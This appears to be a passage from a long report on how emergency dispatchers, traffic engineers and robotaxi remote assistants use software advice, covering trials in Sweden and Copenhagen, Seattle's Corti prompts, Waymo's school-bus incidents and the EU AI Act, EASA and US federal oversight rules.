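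Some dispatchers may have tried to bypass the randomisation too. The trial excluded 350 situations as protocol violations because staff had run another comparison before sending an ambulance, and 200 of these had first been assigned to the group without the score. If dispatchers reran the comparison in the hope of seeing the score, they must have found it useful, but doing so weakened the randomisation. Patients' ages and sexes were similar in the two groups, so this probably didn't distort the result much.

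The gain was similar on a second measure, based on the outcomes the model was trained to predict. The average difference in NEWS between the patient who got the ambulance and those who waited was also larger with the score, but not significantly. Sending the ambulance to the sicker patient first should do some good, but the trial didn't test how much, so these results don't show that patients recovered better.

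Dispatchers departed from the ranking in 19.1% of the situations in which they saw it. The researchers estimate that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed it, 3.9 percentage points more than they actually were. All of that difference comes from the cases in which they departed from the ranking, so in those cases the software's choice was correct about 20 percentage points more often than theirs. This suggests that many of the overrides were mistakes, though not all. NEWS doesn't measure pain, for example, so a dispatcher may have had good reason to send the ambulance to somebody in severe pain with a normal pulse.

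Dispatchers also made little use of the confidence colours. The top-ranked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones, but dispatchers followed the ranking about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had always followed the software when its confidence was high, and decided the other cases as they actually did, they would have chosen the patient with the highest NEWS in 71.8% of cases, almost as often as if they had always followed it. A dispatch centre could therefore let staff decide the low-confidence half of cases with almost no loss of accuracy, provided they could still see the ranking, as they did in the trial.

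### From the model's accuracy to the dispatcher's

| Share of correct decisions | Copenhagen | MADLAD |
|---|---|---|
| Staff without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Staff with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| If staff had always followed the advice | 100% | 72.2% |

Copenhagen's last figure is 100% only because the comparison was limited to arrests that the model had flagged, and it ignores the false alarms.

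The Swedish model was much less accurate in absolute terms, but it could change more decisions. Dispatchers who couldn't see the score chose the patient it ranked first 54.0% of the time, and those who could see it did so 80.9% of the time, so the score changed roughly a quarter of their choices. In Copenhagen, the model could have changed fewer than a tenth of the recognitions.

Following the advice also tied up fewer ambulances in Sweden. The ambulance was going to somebody anyway, so bad advice sent it to the wrong patient but didn't use up a second vehicle. The dispatcher had also asked for the ranking at the moment of choosing, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. Dispatchers who saw the score sent the ambulance a median of 96 seconds after pressing the button, compared with 202 seconds for the others, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

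Accuracy made even less difference in a Dutch hospital trial. Doctors in Maastricht saw a risk score with an AUROC of 0.84, so it ranked a patient with the predicted outcome above one without it 84% of the time. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score changed the treatment plan for one patient in 644. Knowing that a patient is at high risk doesn't help much if the doctor already suspects it, or if it doesn't point to a different treatment.

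A buyer of dispatch software should therefore ask how often its advice would differ from what staff already do, and how often it is right when it differs, because a single accuracy figure for the model measures neither.

### Seattle: prompts to use a nurse line

Seattle's fire department uses software from Corti, a Danish company. Researchers had tested Corti's cardiac-arrest detection in Denmark, and the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, is a co-author of the Copenhagen trial. In Seattle, however, the software's live prompts suggest that the dispatcher transfer a caller to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance straight away.

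The ambulance contractor American Medical Response (AMR) runs the nurse line, which opened in 2022. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported that Corti's software had listened to all the city's emergency medical calls since December 2023. Before that, the department had used it only to check the quality of completed calls. Fire chief Harold Scoggins says the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone.

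A Copenhagen dispatcher who wrongly followed an alert sent an ambulance that nobody needed, whereas a Seattle dispatcher who wrongly follows a prompt may leave a sick person waiting for hours. Wrongly ignoring a Seattle prompt ties up an ambulance. The Seattle prompts only recommend the nurse line, so they can correct a dispatcher who uses it too little but not one who uses it too much. Under the override rule, a fairly weak suspicion that the caller is seriously ill should be enough to reject the prompt.

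In a 2024 Corti press release, Sayre credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the true figure was 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they still used the nurse line at different rates, so whether a caller gets an ambulance may still depend partly on which dispatcher answers. At the same symposium, he said the next step was to turn the system on for more serious calls.

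### What would show that dispatchers use their authority

Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, says the dispatcher has "the ultimate authority" over each call, and that the department doesn't penalise anyone for ignoring a prompt. A penalty would turn advice into an order, but the lack of one shows only that dispatchers are allowed to refuse. To show that they use their judgement, the department would need a record of every prompt, what the caller had said by then, what the dispatcher did and why. It would also need to know what happened to the patient, including how long any ambulance took and what the hospital found. For comparison, it would need the same facts about callers whom dispatchers kept in the ambulance system.

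As with SMART, an acceptance rate alone wouldn't show whether staff were using their judgement. The department could learn more by suppressing a random share of prompts, as the Copenhagen trial did. As an invented example, suppose dispatchers diverted 60% of flagged calls without seeing the prompt and 85% when they saw it. The prompt would change the decision in 25 of every 100 flagged calls, and comparing patients' outcomes in the two groups would show whether those changes helped or harmed them. The Washington, DC, trial *911 nurse triage line* tested a nurse line itself in a similar way, enrolling 6,053 callers and assigning nurses to calls at random.

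Seattle already has some of the means to do this. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026), a city bulletin, describes a new system that links emergency dispatch records with medical outcomes. But the city doesn't track how long callers wait for an ambulance that the nurse line has ordered, and those are the calls in which a wrong prompt would do harm. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged the gap to a city council committee in September. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports him saying that calls identified as lower-level emergencies are "now out of our system" and that tracking them is up to AMR.

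In May the department had no figures showing whether the software helped callers. In September officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating it. The Copenhagen trial paper lists Sayre as affiliated with that university, so the evaluation will be more convincing if outsiders can check the data.

### Who would answer for a wrongly diverted call

The dispatcher would have made the transfer. A nurse in Texas then decides what the caller needs, and AMR decides how soon an ambulance comes. Corti, which supplies the prompts, says its role is to support dispatchers' work, "not replace or override clinical judgment". Both Corti and the department therefore point to the dispatcher as the person who decides, but the dispatcher didn't choose the software and can't control how long AMR takes.

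A death in 2022, more than a year before the live prompts began, shows how hard it can be to establish responsibility even without AI. Pamela Hogan, who was 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, although she called back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that the city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she had died and whether the wait had killed her. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026, which doesn't establish who was at fault.

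The long wait didn't breach AMR's contract, because when the nurse line opened, the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by the line's nurses from the usual time limits and from tracking. Lisa Herbold, who then chaired the council's public safety committee, says she didn't know about the exemption or that most callers sent to the nurse line would still go to hospital by ambulance. Those callers get an ambulance later than they would have without the diversion, and there is no limit on how long it can take.

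The fire department should be the first to answer for a wrong diversion that followed a prompt, because it turned the prompts on, writes the protocols that dispatchers follow, and agreed to the contract that removed the time limits. A dispatcher who ignored clear signs of an emergency should have to explain why, but that explanation will be incomplete if nobody kept a record of the prompt.

Some other cities have kept time limits for ambulances that nurses order, and automatically raise a call's priority if the response is late. Bob Kettle, who now chairs the committee, wants Seattle to track the waits and consider time limits. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins told Beekman that the department hadn't yet asked.

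### What residents were told

The department didn't tell callers that software was listening, and put no notice on its website. It confirmed the practice to The Seattle Times in late May 2026, two months after the newspaper began asking. Corti had advertised the work, and the city's list of AI pilots included a fire department test of Corti, according to The Urbanist, but residents would have had to look for this information. Callers also had no other emergency number to choose.

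The city also did not review the software under its surveillance ordinance, Constantin (2026) reported in *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*. The ordinance covers technology that observes or analyses people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Analysing every caller's speech to help decide who waits for an ambulance seems to fit that description. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he didn't see how the department could avoid a review. The department might argue, though, that emergency calls have long been recorded and the software only analyses what it already had.

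In 2019 a city technology officer warned the department that using AI on medical calls could introduce bias, and recommended safeguards, including a plan to inform the public. Her advice apparently had almost no effect, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). Her memo named accents, disabilities and race as possible sources of bias, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, one of whose writers studies the social effects of language technology, called this use of speech technology a nightmare scenario.

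If the software misinterprets some accents more often than others, or treats slurred or halting speech as a sign of calm, it could steer those callers to the nurse line more often than other, equally ill callers. A dispatcher may not notice, because each prompt looks reasonable on its own. Only a comparison across thousands of calls would show the pattern, and that would require records the city doesn't collect.

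Lombard answers that the department has used AI conservatively and will be open about it from now on, and that patients' confidential information is safe. The department is putting its next project, AI note-taking for firefighters, through the city's full review. Corti says it can't use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers. These replies address privacy and future projects more than the accuracy or fairness of the current prompts. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it wasn't clear whether the system was good or bad, and that the public needed to know much more.

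In November, experts called on the department to suspend the software until it had completed a public evaluation. If the prompts free ambulances for people who need them more, suspension would remove that benefit. But the nurse line ran for well over a year without live prompts, and dispatchers could still transfer callers to it on their own judgement. If the department would rather keep the prompts running, it could suppress a random half of them, track every diverted caller and publish the results.

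## Road traffic: signal-timing advice and remote help for driverless cars

Seattle's traffic engineers also get advice from software, but unlike the city's emergency dispatchers, they can take days to consider it. According to the Seattle Department of Transportation, Seattle was the first North American city to join Project Green Light, in which Google proposes changes to the timing of traffic lights. A driverless car that stops in traffic and asks a remote worker for help needs an answer within seconds. Here the worker gives the advice, and the car's software decides whether to use it.

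### How Green Light makes its proposals

Engineers usually time signals using vehicle counts and a plan of the phases, the periods when each stream of traffic has a green light. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* explains that Google's Green Light software instead uses anonymised phone data to work out an intersection's current signal sequence, then looks for changes that would reduce delay and idling. Most of its proposals move a few seconds of green from one phase to another or adjust the offset, the time between one signal turning green and the next.

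At 30 miles per hour, a car takes 20 seconds to travel the 880 feet between two lights. If the second light turns green 30 seconds after the first, the leading cars have to wait ten seconds. Shortening this delay, called the offset, by ten seconds lets them drive straight through, though it may make the timing worse for traffic coming the other way. GeekWire reported that a ten-second change at two intersections in Seattle's Ballard district reduced stop-and-go traffic at five.

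Engineers use a dashboard to see each proposal and the traffic trends it is based on, and to accept or reject it. Google Research's *Green Light* says engineers can put a change into effect in as little as five minutes, though deciding whether the change is wise may take much longer.

### What engineers have to check

The City of Boston's *Project Green Light* reports that the city has retimed or coordinated more than 10% of its intersections with traffic signals. City engineers check each proposal for safety, feasibility and effectiveness. Google reports the benefit as stops saved for drivers, so the engineers should pay the most attention to effects on everyone else.

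Pedestrians often cross a main road while the side street has a green light. That green must last at least

$$w + \frac{\ell}{s}$$

where $w$ is the length of the "walk" signal, $\ell$ the width of the road and $s$ walking speed. With a seven-second signal, a 63-foot road and the usual American design speed of 3.5 feet per second, pedestrians need 25 seconds. Suppose the side street has 28 seconds of green and the software proposes giving five of them to the main road. The engineer should reject that proposal however many drivers it helps, but could offer the main road three seconds.

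When a signal-timing change affects buses, engineers need to compare its effect on vehicles with its effect on people. A change that saves ten cars five seconds each and delays one bus by five seconds reduces total delay by 45 vehicle-seconds. But if each car carries one person and the bus carries 50, the change adds 200 person-seconds of delay. Engineers also need to know about emergency routes, since a longer queue on a side street might block the exit from a fire station.

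The old signal timing stays in place while engineers consider a recommendation, so a delay only postpones a slight improvement. They can also try a change for a week, watch the crossing and then restore the old timing. Few operators in other transport jobs can test advice so easily.

### Whose figures are they?

In 2023 New Atlas reported Google's estimate that Green Light could reduce stops by 30% and emissions at intersections by 10%. The project covered 70 intersections in 12 cities at the time. Google makes the signal-timing proposals, so it was estimating the potential of its own system.

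Boston's 10% figure comes from the city, but it counts intersections and doesn't show how many proposals the engineers rejected. Google also measures the effect of the Boston changes and passes its analysis to the city, so the city's results are not an independent check. If the software picks intersections where traffic looks unusually bad, some of them would have improved anyway. A city could allow for this by comparing them with similar intersections it left alone. It could also measure the delays to buses and pedestrians itself.

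### When a driverless car asks for help

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Each worker responds to a request from one car, then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another. The workers don't watch the cars continuously.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly placed cones at roadworks, where the software may send a remote worker a question about which lane is closed. In harder cases, the worker can suggest a lane or path for the car. The software keeps checking the car's surroundings before and after the worker responds, and it may stop the car instead of following the suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

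Waymo explained the division of authority more fully in a letter of 17 February, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies. The software makes every real-time driving decision and can use or reject remote workers' advice. The workers answer within seconds, but the software usually resolves the problem before an answer arrives. They cannot drive the cars, though specially trained staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo wrote, staff had never used this tool outside training.

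Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a similar arrangement. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, but Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on the average time spent helping per ride. Seventy workers on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week, so they can't have spent more than about 1.8 minutes per ride. The true average is lower because workers also wait between requests.

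### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's explanation for these incidents doesn't involve remote workers. Waymo gave it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Waymo had designed the software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and drove on to clear the road. The software should have treated the legal duty to wait as a hard constraint that this goal could not override.

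Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. The Austin school district had asked it to stop running cars during student pick-up and drop-off, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, who heads the regulator's defects office. But a Waymo car passed another school bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that the district's count of such incidents had reached 24.

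The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, described the January incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car, which had nobody inside, was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

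A Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The report doesn't explain why the worker gave the wrong answer. Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated video. A missing licence seems unlikely, because the Waymo workers without US licences are overseas. Outdated video is also a weak explanation, because Waymo's typical one-way delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car passed.

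The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asked two things at once and "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The worker may also have taken the other cars driving past as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. Waymo judges its workers on speed as well as accuracy, which could discourage them from taking a second look.

Two days after the preliminary report came out, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet covered it under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB was still investigating the probable cause and had not made that determination. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

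The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November the car-safety regulator began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the software update. The review covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time.

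### Why the software followed a wrong answer

Waymo says its software can reject bad advice. That claim is most convincing when a worker proposes a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. A factual answer is harder for the software to check. The software presumably asked about the bus because it was uncertain, so it had less evidence for rejecting the worker's answer.

The car could still have required more evidence before moving. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 50%, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a worker answers "No", there is still a 2% chance that the bus is loading. Driving on is then justified only if passing a loading bus does less than 49 times as much harm as waiting unnecessarily. Passing the bus could kill a child, while an unnecessary wait might last a minute.

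If a second worker also answered "No", the chance would fall to about one in 2,400, but that assumes the two answers are independent, and they aren't when both workers watch the same video. A safer rule would keep the car stopped as long as its cameras showed an extended stop arm, whatever a worker said. The car might then wait a long time behind a parked bus with a broken arm, but Waymo could send someone to deal with that.

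### Who answers for the worker's "No"?

Waymo should be accountable for the Austin incident whether the worker gave a wrong answer or the software misused it. The company wrote the question, trained its staff and decided how much weight the software gave their answers. Contractors help supervise its workers in the Philippines, which might affect how companies share the cost of a mistake there, but Waymo would still have chosen that arrangement.

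In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that supplying a single necessary input can make someone a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car requesting help could count as partly automated (Level 2) for a few tens of seconds. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes but a person has to supervise it.

The Austin case gives Koopman's argument some support, because the car stayed stopped until the remote worker answered. But the worker had no brake pedal, unlike the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Remote workers also return to the pool after giving advice, so they may not see what the car does next. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for a manoeuvre they can neither watch nor stop. His argument is a better reason to regulate the job strictly than to blame the workers.

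The worker should still have to explain the answer. Waymo logs every interaction, and as with SMART, the log should include what the worker saw at the time. Waymo also decertifies workers immediately for mistakes and requires them to retrain before they return to live work. That may protect the next school bus, but it gives workers a reason to hide their doubts, which a just culture tries to avoid. Decertifying a worker also doesn't fix a badly worded question, which the next worker will receive too.

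### What regulators require of remote staff

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. California adopted its own in April 2026, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives a car information or advice, from a remote driver, who performs some of the driving in real time. By these definitions the worker in Michigan would be an assistant, though California's rules don't apply in Texas.

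The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarises the state's requirements for remote assistance. Companies must train and certify their remote assistants, who need a valid driving licence and must be able to immobilise a car. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using workers in the Philippines. Before a company tests or deploys cars without drivers, it must also describe what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see and how long the signal takes.

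A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed another weakness of remote help, which is that many cars can need it at once. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area. The software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes sends a request for a worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. If 400 cars send requests at once and 70 workers take 30 seconds over each, the last car waits three minutes for an answer. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times that day. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

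Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. This should prevent long waits on the phone, but it won't shorten the queue of cars waiting for advice. Companies must also report cars that become immobilised in traffic, but only if somebody has to retrieve or drive them. They don't have to report a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for an answer and then drives away by itself.

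California police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. If the Austin incident had happened there, the notice would have gone to Waymo, not the worker. Waymo would have had to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car had put people in danger. The rules set no fine, but the DMV can restrict how many of a company's cars may run, and where and when.

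## What European and American rules require

California wrote its rules for one job, the remote assistant. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of software, including systems for marking exams and sending ambulances. It divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the software and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so an organisation running a control room first needs to know whether its software is in that class.

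### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, which marks this year's changes). The category covers software intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, or to decide who gets help first. Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert and Sweden's ambulance ranking fit that description, and so would Seattle's prompts if a European city used them.

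For road traffic, the list covers only "safety components" used in managing and operating it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed that term. Software now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance or makes a service more efficient doesn't count, unless its failure would be dangerous.

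Google's Green Light shows how hard this line can be to draw. Its purpose is to reduce how often vehicles stop, which puts it outside the definition, but a proposal that cuts five seconds from a pedestrian crossing could get someone run over. If the signal equipment rejects any green period too short for pedestrians, a bad proposal only wastes time. If the engineer's review is the only safeguard, it is debatable whether the definition covers Green Light. Google could argue that the review removes the danger, but that would exempt the software from the human oversight rules on the grounds that an engineer already oversees it.

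Providers can also exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. They must document their assessment and register the system. Software that only transcribes an emergency call might qualify, but software that ranks patients shouldn't, because it is meant to influence the decision.

Some older software falls outside the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. Much of Britain's automatic route setting probably fits that description. Optimisers like DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant are more likely to count as AI, since the July amendments list "search and optimisation" among AI technologies.

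### Article 14: what the software must allow

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use. The article names five things those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For the Swedish ambulance ranking, they might mean the following:

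| Ability | Example for an ambulance dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Know that the score ignores how far away each patient is |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Know that a coloured mark can make one patient seem more urgent than the notes suggest |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that orange means the software is less confident |
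| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Send the ambulance to a different patient |
| Stop it safely | Switch the ranking off and carry on dispatching |

The last two are easy to provide and inspect, but awareness is harder. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), legal scholars who studied how the Act treats automation bias, point out that it divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers, and that a duty to make people aware of something is difficult to enforce. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and claim to have complied.

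Such a warning probably wouldn't have helped the pilots who chose the route between two thunderstorms, because they had already considered alternatives. Providers do more to reduce over-reliance by showing a forecast's uncertainty on the map than by describing the bias during training.

Article 14 also requires providers to make staff aware of over-reliance on the software, but not of under-reliance. In the Swedish trial, many of the dispatchers' overrides seem to have been mistakes. Understanding the software's limits should help staff avoid both errors, but a provider worried about a fine has more reason to encourage doubt than justified trust.

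*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with requirements like these. An inspector can check that an override button works without learning whether a tired dispatcher would press it. A better test would be to plant errors in a simulator and count how many staff catch, or to hide the advice in a random share of real cases, as the Copenhagen trial did. Such tests cost more than a checklist, and someone would still have to decide what share of errors staff may miss. The paper also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement.

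### Article 26: what the organisation must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation deploying a system to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support may be the most demanding of these requirements. A dispatcher with full authority to reject a ranking arguably lacks support if six calls are waiting and there is no colleague to ask.

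Deployers must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The logs don't have to show what the dispatcher knew or why they accepted the system's recommendation, so an organisation could comply and still lack the facts needed to judge the decision.

Other duties would have changed what happened in Seattle. Deployers must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. For emergency calls, a public notice is probably the only sensible way to do this, since callers won't want to listen to a disclaimer during an emergency. Public bodies must also assess a dispatch system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, which should lead them to consider how the system handles accents and slurred speech. Road-traffic systems are exempt from that assessment.

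Breaches of Articles 14 and 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities. Many ambulance services are public, so the threat of a fine may be weaker for them than for their suppliers.

### When the duties start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

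| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Basic duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments softened |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, including emergency dispatch and road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

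Until December 2027, an EU ambulance service has no duty under Article 26 to train its dispatchers on a particular tool. It must take measures to support their "AI literacy", but the law expressly doesn't require it to guarantee any level of knowledge.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a private motorway company could buy an old model in 2029 and use it indefinitely without meeting Article 14. A public ambulance service must comply by August 2030 regardless.

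This exemption is meant to spare companies from recertifying products that haven't changed, but it also gives them a reason to keep a poor design. If a provider replaces a confusing display with one that shows how much is at stake in each decision, and that counts as a significant change, the new version has to meet every requirement, while the old one would have remained exempt.

### Why aviation and rail are different

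The AI Act covers air and rail traffic through Annex I, its list of existing product-safety laws, rather than Annex III. Almost none of the Act's duties apply directly under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on civil aviation, railways and motor vehicles. Instead, when the EU writes new detailed rules under those laws, it must take into account the Act's design requirements for safety components, including Article 14.

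The reason is that these industries already have authorities that certify equipment and investigate failures. A maker of air traffic control software would otherwise need approval under two systems, whose inspectors might disagree. An aviation authority is also more likely to know how long a controller has to respond to a conflict.

However, "take into account" is a weaker requirement than "comply with", and the July amendments set no deadline for adopting the new aviation and rail rules. They also moved machinery to the same part of the list, but its new AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

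The obligation to take the Act into account also covers only the design requirements, not the deployer's duties in Article 26. One of those duties is to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A European controllers' union excluded from a project like SMART couldn't rely on that duty, though labour law or aviation rules might help.

Some rail software may not be high-risk. DB InfraGO's assistant is meant to reduce delays and shouldn't be able to cause a collision, so it seems to count as the performance optimisation that the amendments exclude. A tool that recommends how air traffic controllers should keep two aircraft apart would be a safety component under either part of the definition, because its purpose is to prevent a collision and a wrongly recommended turn could cause one.

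### What EASA proposes for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the aviation rules. EASA (2026) summarised its plans in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It distinguishes four levels of AI:

- **Level 0:** the software gathers and analyses information without direct contact with the user or a link to decisions.
- **Level 1:** it helps people to gather information, analyse it or decide. Alerts and recommendations belong here.
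- **Level 2:** people and software work together, and the software can decide or act automatically under human oversight. An action that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it would fit this level.
- **Level 3:** the software operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

EASA's proposals on trustworthy AI are not yet binding. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications, and consulted on it for three months. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the AI Act's design requirements and as a framework that it could later extend to other areas of aviation. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA expects this work to affect regulations including those on air traffic management and controllers' licences. In June 2026 it also published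 a proposed third version of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper.

EASA's approach to oversight is in one way better than Article 14's, because EASA recognises that people may trust software too little as well as too much. EASA also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a clear and workable role, with training, alerts, overrides and a way to recover when something fails. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether that role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, a test that the role of the lone controller on duty during the Überlingen collision would have failed.

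The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the software. A tool needs formal qualification if staff rely on its output unchecked, but may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies that output. Acceptance by a person on duty shouldn't count as verification unless tests show that people catch the errors, though suppliers will be tempted to count it. A controller who has 20 seconds and sees only the forecast that the software used can't verify much.

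### The American memorandum

In the United States, the closest equivalent covers only the federal government's own use of AI. Vought (2025), as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the rules on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum applies to the FAA but not to Seattle's fire department, Alaska Airlines or Waymo.

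The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that some uses qualify, including "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit". An agency official can rebut this presumption only in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

Disputes are likely to be about whether the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could point out that staff review every recommendation and have other information. Under the memorandum, AI can contribute to a decision without being its principal basis, but a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Records of what staff do would help to settle the question. If managers accept 98% of the advice and seldom look at anything else, the advice is the principal basis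 for their decisions, regardless of the written procedure.

For high-impact AI, agencies must:

- test it before deployment and plan how to reduce the risks, using tests that reflect the results they expect in practice
- complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and possible harms, and compares its expected benefit with how the agency already works
- have someone in the agency who wasn't involved in development review that assessment
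- monitor it in use, including for changes in the conditions around it
- train and assess its users periodically, on that particular system
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer human review or appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

The person who accepts the risk must also sign the assessment, which Article 26 does not require. Investigators can then question someone who had time to consider the risk before the software went into use, as well as the employee who clicked "accept". The memorandum also recognises that requiring human approval can be dangerous, for example when a safety mechanism has to act immediately. The agency must still decide who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it.

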